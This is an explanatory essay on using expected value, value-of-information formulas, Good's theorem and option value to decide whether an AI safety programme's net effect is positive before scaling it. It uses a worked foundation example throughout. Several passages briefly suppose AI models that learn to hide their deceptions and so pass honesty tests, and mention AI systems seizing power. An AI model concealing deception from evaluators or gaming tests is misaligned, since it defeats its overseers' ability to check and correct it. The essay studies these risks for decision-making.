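# The value of resolving an AI safety intervention's sign before scaling it

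## What it means for an intervention's sign to be uncertain

AI safety work tries to reduce the harm artificial intelligence might do, from everyday failures to catastrophes on the scale of human extinction. Its interventions include research into how AI models behave, tests that companies run before releasing a model, security measures, laws and public campaigns. Charitable foundations fund some of this work, and the companies that build the most capable models, usually called laboratories, do much of it themselves. Both tend to compare interventions by how much good each does for its cost. For some interventions, though, there is an earlier question of whether they do more good than harm.

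An intervention has a positive sign if its good and bad consequences together leave the world better off than a stated baseline would, and a negative sign if they leave it worse off. The baseline is usually what would happen without the intervention. Scaling an intervention means committing much more money, people or deployment to it than a trial needs. Scaling multiplies harm as well as benefit, so it makes a mistake about the sign more serious.

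In a fictitious example, a foundation has spent $500,000 on a trial of a safety programme. The programme's staff have developed a way of training language models to deceive their users less often, and they send engineers to help laboratories adopt it. They now want $10 million for the full programme. Let 100 points stand for the good it would do if it worked as its staff hope, and suppose for the moment that everyone knew it would do 20. Its sign is then positive compared with leaving the $10 million unspent. But suppose the foundation could instead give the money to laboratories to protect their models from theft, and that these grants would do 30 points of good. The programme would do 10 points less good than the grants, so its sign compared with them is negative.

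The claim that a programme "does harm" is incomplete without a baseline. It may mean that the programme damages the world, or only that its money would have done more good elsewhere. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, used the second, stricter baseline for research projects in a cost-effectiveness model it released in 2023. The model counts against each project the good that the same money would have done if spent directly on interventions.

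### Credence and expected value

Nobody knows in advance what the programme will do, so the foundation has to work with degrees of belief, which philosophers call credences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of a person who strongly believes that she is alive but is much less confident that her next conference talk will go well. Credences usually run from 0 to 1, like probabilities. A credence of 0.5 means suspended judgement, and Rebus Community's *Epistemology, Probability, and Science* gives the example of whether the number of people now living on Earth is odd.

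Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability one assigns to it. Cold Takes' *Expected value* gives the example of a lottery ticket with an 80% chance of being worth nothing, a 15% chance of being worth $1, a 4.9999% chance of $10 and a 0.0001% chance of $100,000. The products are 0, 15, about 50 and 10 cents, so the ticket's expected value is about 75 cents.

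The Effective Altruism Forum article *Expected value* describes a drug with a 40% chance of lengthening a patient's life by two years and a 60% chance of shortening it by half a year. The drug's expected value is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 years. It will probably harm any given patient, but a doctor who gave it to thousands of patients would lengthen their lives by half a year on average. Conversely, a programme can be very likely to help and still have a negative expected value. If it has a 90% chance of doing 10 points of good and a 10% chance of doing 200 points of harm, its expected value is 9 − 20 = −11 points.

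Suppose the foundation has a credence of 0.6 that its programme would do 100 points of good and 0.4 that it would do 100 points of harm. The expected value is 60 − 40 = 20 points, which is again more than leaving the money unspent and less than the security grants. That figure reflects the foundation's state of knowledge. The programme will do either 100 points of good or 100 points of harm, so no one will ever observe a 20-point gain.

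### Doubt about sign and doubt about size

A different programme might be certain to help, with a benefit anywhere between 5 and 500 points. The foundation would then be uncertain only about the size of the effect, and learning the size could not show that the programme was worse than leaving the money unspent. With the training programme, the foundation is uncertain about the direction of the effect, so each further dollar may add to the harm.

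Doubt about an intervention's size can become doubt about its sign, depending on the baseline. Compared with security grants worth 30 points, the programme of unknown size may have an advantage of anything from −25 to +470 points. Funders with good alternatives ordinarily face this problem, even when nobody suspects the programme of doing damage.

Great uncertainty about the size of an intervention's effect can also make its sign hard to compute. In Rethink Priorities' simulations, a project to prevent human extinction could lower the risk, make no difference or raise it, and the default settings gave AI projects a nontrivial chance of raising it. The value of each success or backfire depended mostly on how long humanity would go on to survive and how fast it would spread through space, and the modellers said they were radically uncertain about both. When they allowed for a long future and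 drew 150,000 samples, the estimated expected value swung between positive and negative from one run to the next, and it settled only after billions of samples. The estimate swung because a few extreme cases on either side determined the total. Since the inputs are guesses, the swings are not evidence that AI safety work does harm.

People with long experience in the field put the chance that safety work does good close to even. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview released in October 2025, the host Rob Wiblin asked whether someone doing well-defined safety work could be 60% confident of a net benefit, or whether the odds were closer to 51 to 49. Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later joined the laboratory Anthropic, thought 51 to 49 too generous for anyone trying to improve the very long-run future. He put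 the chance of doing good at "50+ε%", or barely above even, partly because reducing one danger can increase another. For example, a measure that makes it harder for AI systems to seize power may make it easier for the wrong people to do so. Over a horizon of 20 to 50 years, 60 to 40 seemed right to Wiblin for work such as alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what their developers intend. He added that most such work would probably not matter either way. Karnofsky broadly agreed that a narrower scope makes 60 to 40 more reasonable.

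Both men based these figures on impressions rather than data. The figures also don't account for the size of the effects. Near-even odds imply an expected value near zero only if the possible good and the possible harm are about equally large, and the drug shows how unequal they can be.

Wiblin also objected that doubling every kind of safety work at once surely has better than a 51% chance of helping. Karnofsky agreed, explaining that if each person's work is slightly more likely to help than to harm, and the errors are not all in the same direction, the noise shrinks as people are added. Suppose 10,000 independent projects each have a 51% chance of doing one point of good and a 49% chance of doing one point of harm. Together they have about a 98% chance of doing more good than harm. This result depends on the projects being independent. If most safety work backfires through one shared route,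 for instance by hastening the release of dangerous models, then 10,000 projects are hardly safer than one.

### How safety work can do harm

Safety work can speed up the development of AI capabilities. According to *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, advances in safety almost always bring powerful AI closer, because they improve developers' profits and internal tools. If training against deception makes a model more attractive to paying customers, the extra revenue can pay for a more powerful successor.

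A safety intervention can make unsafe systems easier to deploy. Wei Dai, in *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), calls a problem legible when company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they would be unlikely to allow deployment while it remained open. Solving such a problem removes a reason for delay, which leaves less time to work on illegible problems that would not have delayed the release themselves. A laboratory might hold back a model that lies to its testers, then release it after the foundation's training even though it still has a flaw that no tester thought to look for.

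A related risk is complacency. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky worries that a technique may work well enough to persuade people that they have solved more of the problem than they have, so that they move on to other things. For example, managers who see good honesty scores might cut the number of staff who read a model's outputs by hand. Taking more risk because one feels protected is called risk compensation. It need not cancel the original benefit, and *Notes on risk compensation* cautions against treating it as the only effect at work in any real domain.

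Safety work can also displace better work. People drawn to a promising method may try it instead of another approach, and it may fail where the other would have succeeded. For example, the foundation's engineers might persuade a laboratory to drop a rival method that would have caught the deceptions their own training misses.

An intervention's sign can also depend on the reaction it provokes. In global health, as Karnofsky remarked, nearly everyone wants fewer children to die of preventable diseases, while in AI almost any aim has some coalition working for its opposite. An overbearing campaign for one AI law could turn a whole party's legislators against all AI laws.

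Safety work can also do harm in two ways that depend on who uses it. Laboratories adopt much of it voluntarily, and *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* (P(doom) is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe) argues that cautious laboratories therefore adopt the safety measures and slow down, while reckless ones ignore them and take the lead. And a technique that makes AI systems obey reliably will serve anyone who controls them, including a group planning to seize power.

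These arguments describe what could happen, but not how often it does. Most of the routes would also allow the programme to do some of the good it was designed for, so its sign depends on which effect is larger, and ordinary measures of success do not show that. *Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* (Brinkman et al., 2026) treats impact as adoption multiplied by effectiveness. Adoption is fairly easy to see in users, citations and funding, but effectiveness is not. The paper calls a project with adoption but no effectiveness a "hidden failure". Under this formula, if effectiveness is negative, each new user makes the impact worse. The foundation's trial counted the laboratories that took up the training and recorded fewer deceptions on a test, but both results could look just as good if the programme were doing harm.

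Informed people sometimes disagree about an intervention's sign because they disagree about one quantity. Suppose a government considers limiting the most advanced AI development to a few companies. A small group is easier to regulate and coordinate, which lowers the chance that people lose control of AI, but the policy also puts great power in few hands. *Quotes*, a compilation of recent remarks on how AI safety work might backfire, reproduces an exchange on this tension between Wiblin and the policy researcher Helen Toner, in which Wiblin noted that similarly informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2. Assume that the policy halves this risk and adds one percentage point to the risk of an equally bad tyranny. Someone who puts the risk of losing control at 50% would then expect the policy to reduce total risk by 24 percentage points,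 while someone who puts it at 0.1% would expect the policy to remove only 0.05 points and add one, raising total risk from 0.1% to 1.05%.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* similarly argues that drastic measures against superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turns out to resemble earlier technologies. The essay recommends treating uncertainty reduction as a policy goal in its own right.

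### The choices open to a funder or a laboratory

The foundation has four options. It can scale now, which brings the full benefit soonest if the sign is positive and the full harm if it is negative. It can abandon the programme and make the security grants. It can study first, for example by paying researchers to check whether the trained models deceive less or are just harder to catch. That costs money and, if the programme is good, delays its benefits by months. Or it can scale a little, say to $2 million, and watch what happens. This provides evidence from real use at a fifth of the price, but some harms may appear only at full scale, such as a rival deciding to race ahead or a laboratory releasing a model early.

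A laboratory with a new safety technique has the same options, except that it is deciding about deployment instead of money. It can build the technique into all its models, drop it, run experiments on it, or try it in one model and monitor the result.

The best course depends on when it is worth the money and the delay to find out the sign before scaling, and on what the foundation should do if no study within its reach could settle the sign. Philosophers call that predicament cluelessness.

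## What a study of the sign is worth

Before paying for a study, the foundation can estimate how much the results would improve its decision. The value of the information is the expected value of deciding with the results minus the expected value of deciding with present knowledge. Health economists use this method to decide whether a treatment needs another trial. The calculation requires estimates of how likely the programme is to help or harm, how large the benefit or harm could be, and how often the study would give the wrong answer.

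### Perfect information

In the simplest model, a programme does G points of good with probability p and L points of harm otherwise. The expected value of scaling it is pG − (1 − p)L. Abandoning it is worth 0, because the baseline is leaving the money unspent. The foundation's default choice, the one it would make without further study, is to scale the programme if the expected value is positive and abandon it if the expected value is negative.

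Suppose an infallible study could reveal the sign before the foundation chose. With probability p the foundation would learn that the programme does good, scale it and gain G. Otherwise it would abandon the programme and gain nothing. The expected value of choosing with this knowledge is therefore pG.

The value of perfect information is pG minus the value of the default choice. If the default is to abandon, which is worth 0, the difference is pG. If the default is to scale, the difference is pG − [pG − (1 − p)L], which equals (1 − p)L. The foundation abandons by default when pG is smaller than (1 − p)L and scales when it is larger, so the value of perfect information is always the smaller of the two amounts:

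value of perfect information = min(pG, (1 − p)L)

In the foundation's case, p = 0.6 and G = L = 100. Scaling at once is worth 20 points and choosing with perfect information is worth 60, so the information is worth 40. No study that only informs this choice can be worth more than that to the foundation. The table gives the same calculation for other credences, with G and L still at 100.

| Credence that the sign is positive | Expected value of scaling | Default choice | Value of perfect information |
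|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −60 | abandon | 20 |
| 0.4 | −20 | abandon | 40 |
| 0.5 | 0 | either | 50 |
| 0.6 | 20 | scale | 40 |
| 0.8 | 60 | scale | 20 |
| 0.95 | 90 | scale | 5 |

As p rises, pG grows and (1 − p)L shrinks. They are equal at p = L/(G + L), where the value of perfect information peaks and the expected value of scaling is 0. Learning the sign is therefore worth most to someone who is indifferent between scaling and not scaling, and little to someone who is nearly sure of the sign. If Karnofsky is right that the odds of doing good are barely above even, and the stakes are equal, perfect information is near its maximum value. At p = 0.51 it is worth 49 points, while scaling without it has an expected value of 2.

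The same reasoning works for any number of options and outcomes. *Value of information analytical methods* (Rothery, Strong and colleagues, 2020), a guide by a task force of health economists, defines the value of perfect information as the expected result of choosing the best option in each possible state of the world, minus the expected result of the best single option. When there are too many possible states for algebra, an analyst can have a computer draw thousands of them at random. Suppose, for simplicity, that it draws only five values for the programme: 100, 60, 10, −30 and −90 points. Their average is 10, so the default is to scale. A foundation that knew the true value would scale in the first three cases and abandon the programme in the other two, for an average of 34, so perfect information is worth 34 − 10 = 24 points.

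### Why the default choice matters

A study can prevent harm only if the foundation would otherwise have scaled the programme. If the foundation would have abandoned it, the study is valuable because it may uncover a benefit that the foundation would have missed. People who recommend studying a risky programme "to be safe" are therefore assuming that somebody would go ahead without the study.

Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, use the example of a policy that halves air pollution from transport. They suppose that a government would adopt the policy only if it expected the policy to avert more than 500 strokes a year. Their model predicts about 375, with a plausible range of roughly 120 to 800, so by default the government would not adopt it. If the true figure is 300, learning it has no value because the decision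 stays the same. If it is 700, learning it leads the government to adopt the policy, and the gain is the 200 strokes averted above the threshold. If the default had been to adopt the policy, the gain would have come from cases below 500, where learning the true figure would stop the government from adopting a policy that cost more than it was worth.

Two people can put the same value on a study for opposite reasons. Suppose a sceptical member of the foundation's board has a credence of 0.4 that the programme does good. Without a study she would abandon it, so perfect information is worth 0.4 × 100 = 40 points to her, the same as to her colleagues. She values the study because it could show that the programme does good, whereas they value it because it could show that the programme does harm.

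The baseline also affects which option is the default. Suppose abandoning the programme means making the security grants, which do 30 points of good. Scaling would then be 70 points better than the alternative if the programme works and 130 points worse if it backfires. Its expected advantage is 42 − 52 = −10 points, so the default is now to make the grants. Perfect information is worth 42 points, nearly the same as before, but all of that value now comes from the chance of finding that the programme is better than the grants.

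### Studies that can be wrong

Real studies are sometimes wrong. Suppose a study gives the right answer with probability q, whether the programme is good or harmful. With q = 0.8, 80% of good programmes would get a favourable result and 80% of harmful ones an unfavourable one. The foundation plans to scale the programme after a favourable result and abandon it after an unfavourable one.

This plan differs from scaling at once only if the result is unfavourable. If the programme is harmful and the test detects it, the foundation avoids a loss of 100 points. This has probability 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, so the expected saving is 32 points. If the programme is good and the test wrongly finds it harmful, the foundation misses a gain of 100 points. This has probability 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, so the expected loss is 12 points. The study is therefore worth 32 − 12 = 20 points, half the value of perfect information.

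A study with accuracy q saves 40q points and loses 60(1 − q) through mistakes, a difference of 100(q − 0.6). At q = 1 the difference is 40 points, the value of perfect information, and at q = 0.6 it is 0. An unfavourable result at q = 0.6 would lower the foundation's credence from 0.6 to 0.5, at which point scaling is worth 0 and the foundation has no reason to prefer abandoning. At q = 0.55, an unfavourable result would lower the credence only to about 0.55. The foundation would scale anyway, so the study is worth nothing, even though its results are better than chance.

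Some tests are much better at recognising one sign than the other. Let a be the probability that a good programme passes and b the probability that a harmful one fails. The test is worth 40b − 60(1 − a) points to the foundation, or nothing if that figure is negative. The foundation's trial may have been poor at recognising harmful programmes, because models that had learned to hide their deceptions could also have passed it. If 95% of good programmes and 90% of harmful ones would pass such a trial, it would be worth 4 − 3 = 1 point. A test that every good programme passed and half the harmful ones failed would be worth 20 points, as much as the test that is right 80% of the time under either sign.

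Rothery and colleagues call the value of a fallible study the expected value of sample information. To calculate it, the analyst imagines the results the study might produce, works out what the decision-maker would do after each one, and averages the value over them. Rothery and colleagues recommend including the study's likely defects, such as missing data and biased measurement, in the imagined results.

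### Information that cannot change the choice

A study has no value for a choice if none of its possible results would change that choice. This can happen even when the decision-maker is uncertain and the study is good. Suppose the programme's director has a credence of 0.9 that it does 100 points of good and 0.1 that it does 100 points of harm. Perfect information would be worth 10 points to him. But a test that is right 80% of the time would be worth nothing to him, because even after an unfavourable result his credence that the programme does good would be about 0.69, and he would still scale it.

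If the default is to scale, a test that is equally accurate under both signs can change the choice only if its accuracy q satisfies q/(1 − q) > pG/((1 − p)L). The foundation's ratio is 60 to 40, or 1.5, so it needs a test that is right more than 60% of the time. The director's ratio is 90 to 10, or 9, so he needs one that is right more than 90% of the time. If the default is to abandon, the right-hand side becomes (1 − p)L/(pG).

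The same rule applies to limiting advanced AI development to a few companies, which in the earlier example halves the risk of losing control of AI but adds one percentage point to the risk of tyranny. The policy reduces total risk only if the chance of losing control is above 2%. New evidence might cut one person's estimate of that chance from 50% to 10% and raise another's from 0.1% to 1%. Although both would have learned a great deal, neither would have a reason to change their view of the policy, because neither estimate crossed 2%.

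The rule also helps decide when to stop testing. Suppose the foundation can run two independent tests, each right 80% of the time and each costing the equivalent of 5 points. The first test is worth 20 points and the two together are worth 23.2, so the second adds 3.2 points, which is less than its cost if the foundation always runs it. After a favourable first result, however, the second test can't change the decision, because an unfavourable result would bring the foundation's credence back to 0.6 and it would still scale. The foundation can therefore run the second test only if the first result is unfavourable, which has a probability of 0.44. This reduces the second test's expected cost to 2.2 points, so it is worth planning for.

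### Learning one cause of doubt

An intervention's sign usually depends on several unknowns, and a study may address only one. Suppose the programme does harm if the training teaches models to hide their deceptions, which the foundation thinks is 25% likely, or if laboratories respond by releasing their models too early, which it thinks is 20% likely. If the two are independent, the chance that neither occurs is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, the foundation's original credence.

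A perfect experiment on hidden deception would be worth 25 points. In a quarter of cases it would reveal the problem and save the foundation 100 points. Otherwise, the foundation's credence in a positive sign would rise to 0.8 and it would scale as planned. Perfect knowledge of how the laboratories would respond would be worth 20 points. Knowing both would be worth 40 points rather than the sum of 45, because sometimes both problems occur and discovering either one is enough to stop the programme.

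Health economists use the term "expected value of partial perfect information" for the value of knowing one unknown for certain. This is the most that any study of that unknown alone can be worth. In this example, an experiment on trained models could be worth at most 25 of the 40 points, however large or careful it was, because the foundation could not learn from it how the laboratories would respond.

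### Lopsided stakes

In the examples so far, the programme could do as much harm as good. Suppose instead that it has an 85% chance of doing 100 points of good and a 15% chance of doing 1,000 points of harm. Its expected value is 85 − 150 = −65 points, so the default is to abandon it, although it would probably help. Perfect information is worth 85 points, the smaller of 85 and 150, because it would let the foundation keep the likely benefit it would otherwise give up.

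The break-even credence is now 1,000/1,100, or about 0.91. A funder with a credence of 0.95 would scale, expecting 95 − 50 = 45 points, and would value perfect information at 50 points because it would remove a 5% chance of losing 1,000 points. Funders who agree that the programme will very probably work can therefore disagree about whether to scale it without further study. The foundation then gains more from settling whether the chance of harm is 15% or 5% than from confirming again that the programme usually works.

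A test that is right 80% of the time would be worth 85 × 0.8 − 150 × 0.2 = 38 points to the foundation. The foundation would scale after a favourable result, with a 4% chance of the 1,000-point harm. Raising the test's detection rate for harmful programmes from 80% to 90% would add 15 points to its value, while the same improvement for good programmes would add only 8.5. With G = L = 100 and p = 0.6, improving the detection of good programmes is worth more, since a gain of 10 percentage points adds 6 points there and 4 points for harmful programmes.

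### A continuous range of outcomes

Few programmes have only two possible outcomes. Analysts often describe their uncertainty with a normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve, in which values near the average are the most likely and extreme values in either direction are rare. Let m be the mean, or expected value, of scaling compared with abandoning. Let s be the standard deviation, which measures how widely the possible values spread around the mean. About two-thirds of the probability lies within one standard deviation of the mean. The value of perfect information is then

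s·φ(m/s) − |m|·Φ(−|m|/s)

Here |m| is the size of m, ignoring any minus sign. φ(x) is the height at x of the standard normal curve, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Φ(x) is the area under that curve to the left of x, so Φ(−|m|/s) is the chance that the default choice is wrong.

The formula above follows from a result in *Closed-Form Solution of the Unit Normal Loss Integral in 2 Dimensions* (Lee, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi, 2023) for the expected value of a quantity when every negative value is replaced with zero. A foundation with perfect information can make this replacement by abandoning any programme that would do harm. Subtracting the value of the default choice, which is the larger of m and 0, gives the formula.

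| Mean, in standard deviations from 0 | Chance that the default is wrong | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.40s |
| 0.5 | 31% | 0.20s |
| 1 | 16% | 0.08s |
| 2 | 2% | under 0.01s |

As the mean moves away from 0, the value of perfect information falls faster than the chance of error. Moving the mean from 0 to one standard deviation cuts the chance of error to about a third and the value of perfect information to about a fifth. When the mean is far from 0, a mistake about the sign is less likely and also usually small, because most of the probability on the wrong side lies close to 0.

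A wider spread raises the value of perfect information. If the mean is 100 points, perfect information is worth about 0.4 points with a standard deviation of 50 and about 40 with a standard deviation of 200. The website Healthcare Economist writes the same formula as a product whose factors include the standard deviation and a term that depends only on the distance |m|/s, so doubling both the mean and the spread doubles the value.

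For the foundation, learning the sign is worth about 31 points if the programme's effect follows a normal distribution with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 100. The two-outcome model, with the same mean and nearly the same standard deviation, gave 40. The value is lower under the normal distribution because the effect may well be close to zero, and being wrong about the sign of a tiny effect makes little difference.

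Lee and colleagues warn that the formula can mislead if the true distribution is not normal. In the lopsided case above, the mean is −65 and the standard deviation is about 393, so the formula gives a value of 126 points. The correct value is 85, because a normal curve allows gains of several hundred points and this programme can do at most 100 points of good. The formula is therefore poorly suited to interventions with a small chance of catastrophe.

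The formula for the value of perfect information can work well on ordinary data. Lee and colleagues extended it to three options and applied it to a trial comparing one, two or three inhaled drugs for chronic lung disease. At $50,000 for each additional year of healthy life, the single drug was the best option on average and in 80% of the samples they redrew from the trial's data. They estimated the value of perfect information at $1,019 per patient with the formula and $976 by redrawing, a difference within the redrawing method's sampling error. Eliminating the 20% chance of having chosen the wrong treatment was therefore worth about $1,000 per patient, before multiplying by the number of patients who might receive it.

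### Scale and the cost of the study

A study is worth more when it informs a larger commitment, but it often costs the same. Suppose the programme's potential good and harm are proportional to the money spent on it, so that G = L = 100 at $10 million and G = L = 200 at $20 million. The test that is right 80% of the time is then worth 4 points to a foundation deciding on $2 million, 20 points to one deciding on $10 million, and 40 points to one deciding on $20 million.

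Suppose the test takes money and staff time that would otherwise have done 5 points of good. It is worth running if its value exceeds 5 points, which happens when spending on the programme is above 5/20 × $10 million = $2.5 million. A foundation that plans to spend $2 million should not run this test. If it plans to spend $10 million, the test has a net value of 15 points. For any study, the break-even scale is the good forgone by running it divided by its value per dollar committed to the programme.

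The value of perfect information provides a quick check on these sums. It is proportional to size, so it falls from 40 points at $10 million to 5 points at $1.25 million. Below that size, no study costing 5 points can be worthwhile, however accurate it is. Above it, such a study is worthwhile only if it is accurate enough. Rothery and colleagues likewise treat a cost below the value of perfect information as necessary, but not sufficient, for research to be worthwhile.

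Funders can compare study designs in the same way. Suppose tests with 80%, 90% and 95% accuracy are worth 20, 30 and 35 points before costs, and cost 5, 12 and 25 points. Their net values are 15, 18 and 10 points, so the 90% test is the best choice. Funders should also subtract what people lose while a study runs, such as the benefits they would have had from a good programme that the study delays by a year.

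A finding can serve more than one decision. Health economists multiply the value per patient by the number of patients whose treatment the research could affect, giving less weight to later years. *Cost-effectiveness of a cardiac output-guided haemodynamic therapy algorithm in high-risk patients*, for example, used the number of eligible British patients over five years and discounted future benefits at 3.5% a year. By the same rule, if a foundation spends $2 million on the programme every year for five years, the test would be worth 4 points in the first year and slightly less in each later year, or about 18.7 points in all, well above its cost of 5 points. But if new AI models made the result obsolete after one year, the test would be worth only 4 points, less than it costs. Publishing the result might also help other funders who were considering the same programme.

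Some harms grow faster than spending, so the assumption of proportional scaling may not hold. Suppose that doubling the programme to $20 million doubles its possible good to 200 points but triples its possible harm to 300. With p = 0.6, scaling to $20 million has an expected value of 120 − 120 = 0 points, and perfect information is worth 120 points, three times its value at $10 million. The case for studying the sign is then stronger than the foundation would expect from doubling its earlier figure.

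All these figures depend on the credences used to calculate them. The 80% test is worth 30 points if the foundation's credence is 0.5, and 10 points if it is 0.7, so a modest disagreement between colleagues can change the study's value threefold. Rothery and colleagues advise analysts to state all their assumptions. They also warn that analysts often ignore uncertainty about the structure of their model, which amounts to assuming that the model is perfect. A foundation whose model omits a way its programme could do harm will undervalue a study that might detect that harm.

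### Good's theorem

In every example so far, a study is worth at least 0 before subtracting its cost. The statistician I. J. Good proved that this holds generally in his 1967 note *On the Principle of Total Evidence*. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) explains that Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Someone betting on a horse can calculate its chance of winning from the jockey's record alone, or from that record and many other facts. Both probabilities may be correct for the evidence behind them, so Ayer asked why the bettor should prefer the one based on more evidence.

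Good's theorem states that making a free observation before choosing never lowers the expected value of the choice, and raises it unless a single option would be best whatever the result. The proof is that a decision-maker who observes first can pick the best option for each result, while one who doesn't has to pick the same option for all of them. The table applies this to the foundation and its 80% test. Each entry is an option's expected value under one result, multiplied by the probability of that result.

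| | Favourable result | Unfavourable result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale whatever the result | 40 | −20 | 20 |
| Abandon whatever the result | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Choose the better option after each result | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The bottom row's total is never smaller than that of any row above it, because each of its entries equals the largest entry above it in the same column. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this to a government that can either impose one tax regime on the whole United States or choose the best regime for each state. By the government's own measure, the tailored scheme must do at least as well as any uniform one.

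The theorem concerns expected value, so a free observation can still mislead someone on a particular occasion. It also assumes, among other things, that the observation is free in every sense that matters to the decision-maker. An observation that takes money or time, or means losing opportunities, is not free in Ahmed and Salow's sense. Few studies of an AI safety programme would be free in this way, so the value of a study has to be weighed against its price and the delay it causes.

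The observation must also leave the situation unchanged. The philosopher Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* illustrates this with a film in which the comedian Lou Costello has to keep a match dry. When his partner asks whether he is sure it's dry, Costello replies that he lit it a little while ago to check. A safety study could also change the situation if, for example, a laboratory learned from it how to make a model pass the foundation's tests without making it more honest.

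Skyrms adds that the decision-maker must be certain that she will respond sensibly to what she learns, updating her credences by the rules of probability and then choosing the option with the highest expected value. People who overrate a test do not meet this condition. Suppose the programme's director, with his credence of 0.9, thinks a test is right 95% of the time when it is right only 80% of the time. He would then abandon the programme after an unfavourable result. On average he would save 8 points by stopping a harmful programme and lose 18 by stopping a good one, so the free test would leave him 10 points worse off.

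Knowing something can also change the value of the options themselves. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives the example of a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography. She would rather read the crime novel, but a free plot summary would spoil it. Good's proof assumes that making the observation doesn't change the value of each option in a given state of the world.

In Ahmed and Salow's own counterexample, someone glances at an unmarked clock face whose single hand can point in any of 60 directions, and she can judge its position only to within one step. If the hand is at 53, she learns only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so she thinks it two-thirds likely that the number is even when it is odd. The reverse happens whenever the hand is at an even number. If she can pay 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 when she has the right parity, looking at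 the clock will lead her to buy the losing bet every time. The example assumes that she cannot tell exactly what evidence she has received, which some philosophers reject. Ahmed and Salow accept that the point is disputed, but argue that a supposed platitude should not depend on it.

Skyrms notes that Good's theorem fails in evidential decision theory, which judges an action partly by what it indicates about the world, not only by what it causes. Someone who follows that theory may turn down free information because accepting it would be evidence of something bad. Good's theorem also assumes a precise credence for each possibility, and Good later worried that it might fail without one.

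Despite these exceptions, the calculations hold for the foundation, provided that it understands its tests and that testing does not alter the programme. Because of the exceptions, though, its staff should decide in advance how they will respond to each possible result, since a study is worth its calculated value only if they respond as planned.

Versions of the theorem predate Good's proof. The philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched one in a 1920s manuscript that Skyrms later found in an archive, and the logician Janina Hosiasson published a related argument in 1931. Leonard Savage proved a form of the theorem in 1954. Raiffa and Schlaifer, in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), turned the idea into a practical method for deciding how much data to collect, and Ronald Howard developed it further in *Information Value Theory* (1966).

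## Studying first, scaling in steps, or waiting

The calculations so far mostly left out the time a study takes. Studies take months or years, and a programme that waits for results does neither good nor harm in the meantime. The foundation therefore has to decide when to scale as well as whether to. Economists study such choices using the concept of option value, which health agencies also use to decide when to pay for new treatments.

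### Option value

Option value is what someone gains by keeping a choice open until they know more. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a paper of the same year, developed the idea for environmental decisions. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates it for a planner who chooses in each of two periods whether to preserve a tract of land or develop it. The planner learns how much good each use would do at the start of the second period. Development is permanent, so a planner who develops the land in the first period has no choice left by then.

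A planner who has preserved the land can then pick the better use. A planner who expects to learn nothing has to choose by the averages. The difference between the two is the option value:

option value = E[max(preserve, develop)] − max(E[preserve], E[develop])

Here E means expected value, and "preserve" and "develop" stand for the benefits of each use in the second period. The difference is never negative, for the same reason that a free observation never lowers the value of a choice in Good's theorem, and it doesn't depend on the planner disliking risk. Arrow and Fisher called the difference quasi-option value to distinguish it from an older concept that does involve attitudes to risk. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision.

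Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a similar theory for business in their book *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). In Fisher's summary, a firm can spend $1,000 on a factory that will make one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 this year. From next year the price will be either $150 or $50 permanently, with equal probability, and the interest rate is 10%. Building now brings in $100 this year and an average of $100 in every later year. That income is worth $1,100 today, so the firm gains $100 on average. If the firm waits a year, it will build only if the price rises, and it will then gain $650. A 50% chance of $650 a year from now is worth about $295 today. Waiting is therefore worth about $195 more than building now, even though building now is also profitable on average.

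If the firm could sell the factory for what it paid, it would have no reason to wait, because it could build now, collect the first year's income and sell if the price fell. If it would learn nothing about the price by waiting, delay would only lose it a year's income. Delay is worthwhile only if the decision-maker will learn something in the meantime that could change the choice, and if going ahead would be hard to undo.

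### The foundation's choice over two periods

Suppose the foundation's test takes a year, and a quarter of the programme's total effect, good or bad, would fall in that year. As before, the credence in a positive sign is 0.6, 100 points are at stake either way, and the test is right 80% of the time.

If the foundation scales now and can never reverse the decision, the expected value is 20 points, as before. A test would be useless, because the foundation could not act on the result.

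If the foundation studies first, it gives up the first year's effect, which leaves 75 points of good or harm at stake. The programme is good and passes the test with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. It is harmful and passes with probability 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. The foundation scales in both cases, so the expected value is 0.48 × 75 − 0.08 × 75 = 36 − 6 = 30 points.

The foundation could also scale now, run the test during the first year and stop the programme if the result is unfavourable. The first year is worth a quarter of 20, or 5 points. If the foundation is certain to be able to stop, the later years are worth 30 points, the same as when it studies first, for a total of 35.

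The foundation may be unable to stop the programme, however. Let r be the probability that it can stop if it tries. The probability that the programme is good but the result is unfavourable is 0.12, and the probability that the programme is harmful and the result is unfavourable is 0.32. If the programme continues after an unfavourable result, its later years contribute 0.12 × 75 − 0.32 × 75 = −15 points to the expected value. The foundation fails to stop with probability 1 − r, so scaling while studying is worth 35 − 15(1 − r) = 20 + 15r points. That exceeds the 30 points from studying first only if r is more than two-thirds.

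| Course of action | Expected value in points |
|---|---|
| Scale now, irrevocably | 20 |
| Wait a year without studying, then scale | 15 |
| Study first, then decide | 30 |
| Scale now while studying, certain of being able to stop | 35 |
| Scale now while studying, with a 50% chance of being able to stop | 27.5 |

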